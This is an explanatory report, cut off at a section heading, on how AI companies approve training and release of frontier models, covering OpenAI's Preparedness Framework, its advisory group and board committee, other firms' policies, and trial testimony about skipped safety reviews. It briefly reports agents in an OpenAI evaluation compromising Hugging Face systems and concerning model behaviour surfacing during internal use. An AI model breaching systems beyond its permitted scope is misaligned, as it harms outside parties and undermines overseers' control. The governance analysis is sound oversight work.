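# Informal decisions and formal safety sign-off in AI companies' release governance

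## How a model gets from training plan to release

Release governance is the set of rules and habits an AI company uses to decide whether to train a new model, let its staff use it and offer it to customers. In September 2023, AI companies began publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one, and names the people who must approve the next step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

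A framework describes how approval should happen, but in practice people may make the decision earlier, in conversations, launch plans and preparatory meetings, and leave little record of it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody who attended the meetings before a safety committee's approval at an AI company appears to have published a first-hand account of them. Outsiders have to rely on policies, testimony, company statements and research on committees elsewhere.

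### From computing power to general release

A new model passes through about five decisions: whether to commit computing power to a large training run, whether to continue or pause that run, whether to let staff use the model inside the company, whether to offer it to a few outsiders, and whether to offer it to everyone. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that writes guidance for AI developers, recommends a similar order, with a forecast of capabilities before development starts and a limited, experimental release before a full one. The order can vary, and a company may keep training a model that its staff already use. Companies seldom publish who attends which meeting. When they don't, readers can only guess the likely participants from the work to be done.

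Companies commit computing power long before there is a model to test. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company plans its capacity around the capabilities it expects six, twelve and eighteen months ahead, and that the "most intense internal conversations" at OpenAI are about how to divide computing power among teams. Fortune (2024), relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI budgeted computing power at quarterly meetings and that senior managers routinely refused requests for more from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. If that account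 is right, safety researchers had to request computing power from research leaders and top executives, who made the decisions. The board is presumably involved only in the largest contracts.

A company can still stop a training run after it has started. In the summer of 2026, after agents in an OpenAI evaluation had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It does not name the people who ordered the pause, but it does name the teams that handle smaller stops. When monitoring raises an alarm of the highest priority, the safety, security and research teams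 have thirty minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff on call can therefore make some of these decisions without a committee. A pause also pushes back the release date, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted when OpenAI first held back work on Astra.

Internal deployment follows, often while training continues. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". No customer sees the model at this stage, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model do things that no outside copy can, such as read private code or launch training runs. OpenAI's *Frontier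 Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to models deployed internally.

Early signs in the training of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview pointed to very strong capabilities. Anthropic therefore arranged a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before, according to the model's system card. A system card is the document a company publishes to report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card, staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about twelve lines of assessment in parallel. The model passed, and employees received an early version on 24 February 2026.

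In a limited release, a company gives the model to selected outsiders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cyber defence, and said that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to withhold the model from everyone else. The decision that mattered most to the public was therefore a judgement outside the framework's requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) instead set out a plan to limit particular uses, making the model available soon but opening advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers. Presumably, security and product staff choose such partners, lawyers write the terms, and the chief executive takes an interest in the decisions.

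The frameworks tend to prescribe a fuller procedure for general release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, internal teams usually test what the model can do, test the safeguards if the model crosses a threshold, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Their findings go to the people designated in the company's framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Meanwhile, product, legal and communications staff have to start preparing prices, contracts and announcements well before release.

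With each of these steps, a company has more to lose by later refusing to release the model. If it stops late, it loses the use of the finished model, the work its staff have built around it, the trust of partners who planned for it, and perhaps its place against a competitor. The computing power already used is gone either way, so it is no reason to release. After general release, the company can withdraw access but cannot take back the help users have already had from the model, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies. But the evidence about the model improves with time. Those who commit the computing power have the most freedom to refuse but only forecasts to go on, while those who approve the release can have test results and weeks of internal experience.

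### Sign-off and the effective decision

Formal sign-off is the recorded approval of a training run or release by the person or body named in the company's rules. The effective decision is the earliest point after which the outcome was unlikely to change, whether or not anyone recorded it. A pre-meeting is a discussion among some or all participants before an approval meeting.

Formal sign-off normally records who signed and when, but the effective decision may leave no such record. Dating it requires judging whether an objection on a given day would have changed the outcome, and two careful people with the same documents may reach dates weeks apart. The effective decision can also be against release, and it may come long before a committee formally declines the release.

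Informal talk can prepare a question that stays open until the formal sign-off (preparation), settle the question in advance so that the sign-off only confirms the result (ratification), or replace the required approval altogether (bypass). Bypass is the easiest to prove, because a required document is missing or carries the wrong date. Preparation and ratification can produce identical paperwork. In Anthropic's account of its own process, for example, subject experts document their findings about a model, the company solicits internal feedback, and the materials then go to a named officer for the "ultimate determination" of how the model bears on the company's assessment of risk. That description would be accurate whether the officer often sends the work back or has never done so.

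A committee that ratifies an earlier decision may confirm a sound choice if the right people examined complete evidence beforehand. But its review then adds little protection, and members who were not in the earlier conversation have lost the chance to affect the result.

### Why people meet beforehand

There are good, ordinary reasons to hold pre-meetings. A committee that first sees two hundred pages of test results on the morning of the vote will either approve the release without properly reviewing them or postpone the decision. In a pre-meeting, a specialist can find a mistake in an evaluation, an engineer can admit doubts without embarrassing a manager in front of the chief executive, and the chair can learn that the security team plans to object.

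Anthropic reports that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. An early discussion might catch such errors. The Frontier Model Forum similarly holds that outside reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the designs can still change. It also holds that outside reviews of the whole safety argument work best with enough time and repeated exchanges between reviewers and developers.

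Little research directly examines talk before meetings. *Linking pre-meeting communication to meeting effectiveness* (Allen, Lehmann-Willenbrock and Landowski, 2014) looked at four kinds of conversation just before workplace meetings: small talk, work talk, shop talk and talk that prepared for the meeting. Small talk predicted how effective participants thought the meeting was, even after the researchers accounted for good meeting procedures. The study was correlational, and the researchers called for experiments to test causation. It also measured people's impressions of meetings rather than the quality of safety decisions, and the conversations took place minutes beforehand rather than at a separate session days earlier. The study modestly supports the idea that informal talk helps a meeting run well, but it doesn't show that a committee stays free to refuse.

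### An invented launch

The following company and its dates are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The sales team promises partners a launch on 15 April, provided the safety review is complete |
| 5 April | Test results fall due, and the safety team delivers them |
| 8 April | Pre-meeting of the heads of research, product, safety, security and legal |
| 12 April | The safety committee meets and approves the release |
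| 15 April | The company announces the model |

On these dates, the approval can be a real choice. The committee has had the results for a week, the results were available at the pre-meeting, and three days remain to write to the partners and postpone. The 1 March promise adds pressure, but it was conditional. The five heads' meeting on 8 April was preparation as long as they left the question open.

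If the test results instead slip to 13 April and nothing else changes, the committee approves the launch on 12 April without them. The decision can stay open for another day or two if the committee makes its approval conditional and names someone who will read the results and can stop the launch. Otherwise, the committee has ratified the launch plan.

If the pre-meeting were moved from 8 April to 2 April, before the results of 5 April, its effect would depend on what the five heads agreed there. They might agree which results would stop the launch, which would be the best kind of preparation. But they might instead agree to launch. The results would then arrive too late to inform that agreement and could only be grounds for overturning it, which is harder, and on 12 April the committee would probably ratify what its senior colleagues had settled ten days before.

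If the promise is moved to 13 April, after the committee has met, a refusal disappoints nobody outside the company, and the committee has the most freedom to decide. If the announcement is moved up to the afternoon of 12 April, an hour after the committee meeting ends, journalists already have the text and partners have scheduled their own notices by the time the members vote. The members may still vote no, but the vote is close to a formality unless somebody has arranged a way to cancel. If the committee meeting slips to 19 April, four days after the launch, the company has bypassed the committee by releasing the model without the approval its rules required, whatever the minutes later record.

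### Signs an outsider can look for

The order of dates is the simplest sign of whether an informal decision came before the formal sign-off, but the public usually has only some of the dates. For Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it judged on 7 August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September. It launched the model on 3 September. OpenAI's posts do not include when leadership signed or when anyone first promised a partner access, the two dates that mattered most in the invented example.

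Completeness of evidence concerns what the deciders knew when they decided. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview finished before internal use began, so the order was right. But *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. This gap does not show that the outcome was fixed in advance, because some behaviour appears only over long sessions on a real network, and a day of tests may have been unable to reveal it. The gap would be stronger evidence of a fixed outcome if the company could have obtained the results within a week and had chosen not to wait.

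A prepared alternative is a worked-out plan for something other than the proposed launch, such as a later date or a release to partners only. If members don't have one when they make the decision, they must ask colleagues to devise one under deadline, and many will prefer to approve the launch. Recorded dissent, with names and reasons, shows that somebody presented the opposing case to the people deciding. A lack of recorded dissent is harder to interpret, because doubts may have been resolved at a pre-meeting or never voiced.

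Changed or refused proposals are the strongest evidence that review affects outcomes. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale. These cases show that plans at both companies can change, but not that a formal approval step changed them. A committee that has never refused anything may still have influence if teams withdraw weak proposals before they reach it. Distinguishing that committee from a rubber stamp would require comparing the proposal as it stood before the pre-meeting with the version after the vote. Those drafts, if they exist, are in company files. Internal auditors might be able to see them, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes release gates, escalation and override controls among the things such auditors could examine.

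## What the published policies say about who decides

A policy can give people four powers over a release. Advisers study the evidence and recommend an outcome. A decision-maker accepts or rejects the recommendation. Overseers can ask the decision-maker for documents and explanations, beforehand or afterward. Veto holders can stop a release that the decision-maker wants. The word "review" can cover any of these powers, so readers have to work out which one a safety committee held to know whether it could have stopped a launch.

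### OpenAI's documents and their dates

Two OpenAI documents appear to have been in force in late 2026. One is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The other is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI added on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with California and European Union law. The Frontier Governance Framework calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and mostly refers readers to that framework's appendix for who approves a deployment. A single page from April 2025 therefore still set out the approval chain for the models OpenAI released in autumn 2026.

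On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) described this plan as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level, and still cited the existing framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a further framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the existing framework by 18 November, the date of its latest general account of the process.

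OpenAI's update to the framework is later than planned. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to make the update before any of its models reached a Critical level. The existing version requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but has no separate procedure for deciding whether the specification is good enough. OpenAI described safeguards for Critical capabilities when it designated Astra, so it may consider this requirement met.

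### From test results to the chief executive

The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

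OpenAI must first establish that its framework covers a launch. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, significant changes in how it offers an existing model, and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides ambiguous cases. This is one of the few matters on which the SAG makes the final decision. It also approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm.

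Staff then run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or having outside specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The SAG considers the scores but is not bound by them, because OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This is sensible, since a flawed test can give a misleading score. It also gives the people making the judgement something to discuss before they meet.

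If the model has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well each protection works, what risk remains and where the information is weak. The SAG can recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different deployment conditions. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

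The SAG depends heavily on whoever writes these two reports, but neither has a named team as its author. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company's May 2026 framework listed a Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to it. If the work has moved to other teams, the approval chain would look the same on paper, but the evidence might come from people with different managers and deadlines.

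The SAG sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as its chief executive (Sam Altman) or a person the chief executive designates. That one person makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk, and is responsible for giving the safety work enough resources. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the designee's name.

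### How much the advisory group can do

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members, and may reappoint members when their one-year terms end. OpenAI says it wants both continuity and fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but this arrangement also makes members depend on the leadership whose launch plans they assess for reappointment. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the published policy gives a majority no right to overrule the chair's recommendation.

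The leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. Presumably the company wanted to prevent the group from blocking a launch by never reaching a view. The clause sets no conditions, such as an emergency or a minimum period for the group to finish its work. A launch without the SAG's advice could therefore comply with the framework, even though it would look like a bypass, because the approval that counts is the chief executive's.

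If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because staff learn something new about a model's safety, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track the report. The chair should also coordinate with the leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI wrote this provision for sudden dangers rather than late launches. It sets no deadline and relies on the chair and the leadership talking directly, which is probably the only workable arrangement in an emergency.

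The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to remove the leadership's ability to override the SAG. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, the beta of December 2023, made a similar argument. It proposed that a risky deployment should require the agreement of all four groups (the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board) and that each should be able to halt work in an emergency. Its example was the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it.

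If the SAG could veto a launch, the product team would have a reason to consult it months before the final meeting, and the launch plan might never reach the stage where a refusal would be embarrassing. According to the commentary, vetoes need not paralyse the company, because people can disagree without using one. The stronger objection is that a veto has little force if the person it restrains appoints its holders every year, so the Future of Life Institute's proposal would need a change in the appointment rules to have its full effect. Leaving the decision with one identifiable executive also has some merit, because that person cannot later blame a committee.

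### From the beta to the current version

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the beta created the Preparedness team and the SAG. The 2025 revision kept the SAG as adviser and the leadership as decision-maker, and changed the evidence used in decisions more than who held power over them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that Capabilities Reports replaced the "scorecard" and that Safeguards Reports would now guide deployment decisions. The company also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they played no part in its actual work.

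The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the Preparedness team to regular safety drills, to test whether the company's procedures would hold up under business pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that commitment and gave drills a lower priority than continuous testing of its safeguards by people who try to defeat them. That testing may be better at finding weaknesses in a model, but it is less likely to show how a committee would handle bad news two days before a launch.

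### The board committee and its independence

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the chief executive's decisions on behalf of the board. Under the April 2025 framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from the leadership. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

If the board can only reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, the release goes ahead when the board does nothing, whereas a release that needs the board's approval would wait. To use its power to reverse, the board has to learn of the decision, agree that something is wrong and act before customers have the model. OpenAI's framework has no deadline for the leadership to inform the committee.

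OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) had described a firmer role for the SSC. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", oversees launches and can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee can order a delay alone. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 sets out the committee's veto more clearly than either the update or the framework that describes how OpenAI makes its decisions. The committee can require additional protections, up to halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit the release.

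The committee's role in writing the rules is also uncertain. In 2024 OpenAI planned an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. Changes to the 2025 framework follow the usual process, in which the SAG recommends and the leadership decides. OpenAI commits to present material updates of its Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC "for oversight" and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that oversees risk for the purposes of EU law. OpenAI could meet both commitments without the SSC voting on an update.

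Altman sat on the SSC when OpenAI created it in May 2024, which invited an obvious question about its independence. OpenAI answered that September by making it an "independent Board oversight committee" without him. OpenAI named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, a professor who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of Quora
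- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony Corporation

None of them was an OpenAI executive, so the change gave the committee some independence from management. But they were still OpenAI directors and relied on management for many of their briefings, although OpenAI also promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams. That contact matters because a director who hears only from the chief executive will find it hard to know which concerns staff raised and then dropped.

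Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) confirmed that he was joining the non-profit's board and would serve on the committee. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) adds that Kolter remained the committee's chair and that Christiano became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the business the non-profit oversees. An observer can normally follow the discussion of a commercial plan but cannot vote against it.

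Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped pioneer training models on human judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advised the US government's centre for AI standards. On the day he announced his appointment, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He has plainly not joined to reassure the public, though a sceptic could count his earlier employment against him. He has more technical knowledge of the subject than most company directors. His influence will depend on when the committee sees a proposal and what it can do then.

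### Training, internal use and the written record

The approval chain is less complete for the earlier steps in a model's development. Neither OpenAI framework requires the SAG's recommendation before the company commits computing power to a training run. The April 2025 framework does cover some internal systems, mainly AI agents that substantially extend what the company's models can do. At the High level for cybersecurity, it requires protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI can also apply the framework at a point it chooses during training if its forecasts suggest severe risk.

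The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. By November, OpenAI had moved partway toward this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. In its September guidelines, OpenAI also argued that any frontier reinforcement learning run should need structured safety documentation to continue. It described a full safety case, an evidence-based argument used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal.

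These changes put a checkpoint at the point when internal staff first get access, early enough for a refusal to make a difference, but they don't clearly give the SAG control of it. OpenAI says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This wording may only mean that minor decisions don't need a senior committee. It could also let the teams that run the training approve the next stage themselves, and outsiders can't tell which reading OpenAI follows.

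OpenAI promises to document the reports that the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. Under the newer framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. For major deployments, it publishes the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for deploying the model.

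No rule requires the SAG to record a minority view, or the company to announce that its chief executive has rejected the group's recommendation. The same framework does require disclosure in another case. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change. A similar commitment for rejected recommendations would let outsiders count how often the chief executive overruled the group. At present, they can't tell whether a long run of approvals means that the two always agreed or that OpenAI didn't disclose their disagreements.

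### Other companies

METR lists accountability among the common elements of companies' safety policies, but describes it as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. The other large developers' 2025 policies show how much those intentions vary. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 texts are evidence of how each company chose to distribute authority at the time, but may not reflect its rules in late 2026.

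Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer was the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Before proceeding, the two had to share their decision, the underlying report and the feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors to its board. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

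This arrangement improved on OpenAI's by requiring a second person to agree and by giving the overseers the evidence while they could still object. But the policy gave neither the board nor the Trust a vote on individual releases. The Trust has considerable power over the board, but it exercises that power through appointments, which are too slow to settle a launch planned for the following week. Both decision-makers also belonged to the company's senior management. Anthropic's 2026 process still ends with a named officer, which suggests the role has remained central.

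Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned the approval of response plans for dangerous capabilities to "appropriate" governance bodies, and listed the company's AGI Safety Council among its examples. That wording lets the company choose the body for each case, and makes it harder for an outsider to say that the wrong one approved a plan. In September 2025 the company extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

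Microsoft described more exactly how advice led to a decision. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates received a model's assessments with a recommendation and made the final decision. They also had to consider whether staff had made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do, which gave them a reason to question the evidence as well as the conclusion. Microsoft placed the process under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight.

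Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model at the critical risk level and would not release one at the high level unless it could reduce the risk. Senior leaders would make the judgement. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. The duty to reduce a danger does not in itself give a risk owner the authority to refuse a launch.

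| Company and text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule or oversee | Training and internal use | Record and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with later statements | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board can reverse; SSC oversees and can delay | Partly covered; safety review before each stage since 2026 | SAG's reasoning recorded; test results and reasons published; no rule on dissent |
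| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Staff, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust informed beforehand | Further training covered | Reports and internal feedback recorded; summaries published |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | No single adviser named | "Appropriate" governance bodies | No separate veto described | Some large-scale internal deployment covered | Written safety case |
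| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, through a written recommendation | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversight and internal audit | Development pauses if staff cannot reduce the risk enough | Written assessments and recommendation |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff who assess the risk | Senior leaders | No separate veto described | Development stops at critical risk | Written risk assessment |
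| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners handle particular dangers | No release committee described | No separate veto described | No separate approval described | Plans to publish test results |

None of the six policies requires a safety committee outside management to approve each release in advance. Executives or bodies that answer to them decide, and directors can intervene if they learn enough in time.

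### What the rules leave open

OpenAI's frameworks set no quorum for the SAG, so under the published rules the chair and one other member could agree on a recommendation by themselves. The frameworks also set no minimum time between the delivery of a report and the recommendation. The SAG could receive both reports an hour before it met and still follow the published procedure.

The frameworks also do not require minutes. A record of the SAG's decision and reasoning could be thirty pages or one paragraph, and a paragraph written afterwards would not show who spoke, who changed their mind or what the first draft recommended. OpenAI has also published no rule on conflicts of interest within the group. Its members are OpenAI leaders, so they may be asked to assess safeguards their own department built, or to delay a product on which their colleagues' targets depend. OpenAI may well have internal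 rules on these points, as many large companies do for their committees.

No clause covers discussion before the meeting, so the chief executive may tell the chair which outcome would be convenient, and the chair need not report the conversation to the other members. Banning informal contact would be foolish, but a short note of who had discussed the recommendation with the leadership beforehand would take little effort and give the SSC a good deal of useful information.

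A published policy can prove who had the authority to approve a release on a given date. It can also help prove some failures, because an investigator can compare the required approval with the records, as in the disputes over whether earlier OpenAI models had passed the company's former Deployment Safety Board. But it cannot prove who actually made the decision. This is especially hard to establish under OpenAI's rules, which let one person make the final decision without a meeting. The chief executive could decide in March, during a conversation about the launch date, and still sign a valid approval in May, on the afternoon he received the SAG's recommendation.

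## Testimony and staff accounts of particular releases

Much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's leaders used their approval rules comes from the dispute over Sam Altman, its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had taken his side. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the organisation's non-profit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and former directors and executives testified about how particular models had reached the public.

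### The Deployment Safety Board

Three of the disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's models before the company set up the SAG. In March 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published a long account of Altman's dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her work, describes a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft. This committee was almost certainly the DSB, because a trial witness used that name when she described one of the same episodes.

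OpenAI does not appear to have published the DSB's rules. Outsiders know them mainly from complaints that someone had broken them, so basic points remain unclear, such as whether a small trial needed the same approval as a worldwide launch.

The quality of the DSB's reviews is uncertain too. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, gave sworn testimony that was recorded before the trial and later played to the jury. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running notes on the trial, that she compared making AI models to alchemy and called the safety board's methods "somewhat less slapdash" as time went on. A missing DSB approval is therefore good evidence that someone skipped a required step, but weaker evidence that a dangerous model reached the public.

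### ChatGPT and the outside directors

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner told a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In her deposition, she repeated that she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

Two other directors at the time support her account. According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that such a large launch had happened without any word to them. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley also testified about Altman's failure to tell the board of the decision.

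The evidence that the outside directors did not know about the launch is strong. All three were on the board and testified under oath, and only Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, had an obvious tie to him (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). "The board" is a loose term here, though, because Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, were directors as well as executives and presumably knew about the launch.

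Altman told the court that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His answer was about the whole breakdown of relations, and in it he neither admitted nor denied that he had kept the launch from the directors.

It is less clear which rule he broke, if any. McCauley said the board's mandate was to be able to oversee the business beneath it, but the reported testimony mentions no requirement that directors approve a product. Nor does it establish whether an internal safety body had examined ChatGPT before its release. Management seems to have made the effective decision without the outside directors, but it is unclear how that decision related to any formal sign-off.

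### GPT-4 in India

The best evidence of a bypass concerns a trial of GPT-4 in India. Rosie Campbell testified in court in May 2026 that Microsoft had offered a version of the model there through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it. Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on its AGI readiness team and left in 2024 after the company disbanded that team. TechCrunch's account of her testimony does not include how she learned of the trial. Hagey's sources also described a test in India without the committee's approval, and said Altman had not told the board about it.

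In the cross-examination TechCrunch describes, OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute the event. They got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether the DSB had seen the model.

Campbell did not consider this version of GPT-4 a large risk, but she worried about precedent, because OpenAI would need staff to follow its safety procedures reliably once its models became more powerful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, also told the court that the process mattered. A company could reasonably allow more flexibility for a low-risk model tested in a single market by writing an exemption into its rules, but there is no sign that OpenAI had done so.

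Responsibility for the missing approval is less clear. Both TechCrunch and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describe the trial as Microsoft's. The commentator thezvi, who is sharply critical of Altman and draws on Hagey's account, writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" it. If Altman knew in advance, he went around his own company's review body. If he found out later, Microsoft ignored a joint procedure, and Altman's failure was to keep the news from his directors. In both cases, this was a bypass, because people in India were using the model before the DSB had reviewed it.

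### Three features and one approval

Hagey also reported that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. As a director, Toner could know first-hand what Altman told the board, but she would have needed the DSB's records or the word of someone who was there to know what it had decided. The published summaries of Hagey's account do not identify Toner's source. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner made the broader charge that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024).

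Several explanations fit this account. OpenAI may have bypassed the DSB by releasing the other two enhancements without approval. The enhancements may instead have still been awaiting review when Altman wrongly told the directors it was over, in which case the DSB's process was intact but the board was relying on false information about it. Or committee members may have told Altman informally that they expected to approve all three, and he reported this as a decision. No public evidence favors this last explanation over the others, but mistaking an informal expectation for a decision is easy in a company that settles much of its business in conversation.

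Comparing the dates of the DSB's decisions with the release dates of the three enhancements would probably answer the question. OpenAI does not appear to have published either list, and the case is undetermined.

### Murati's deposition

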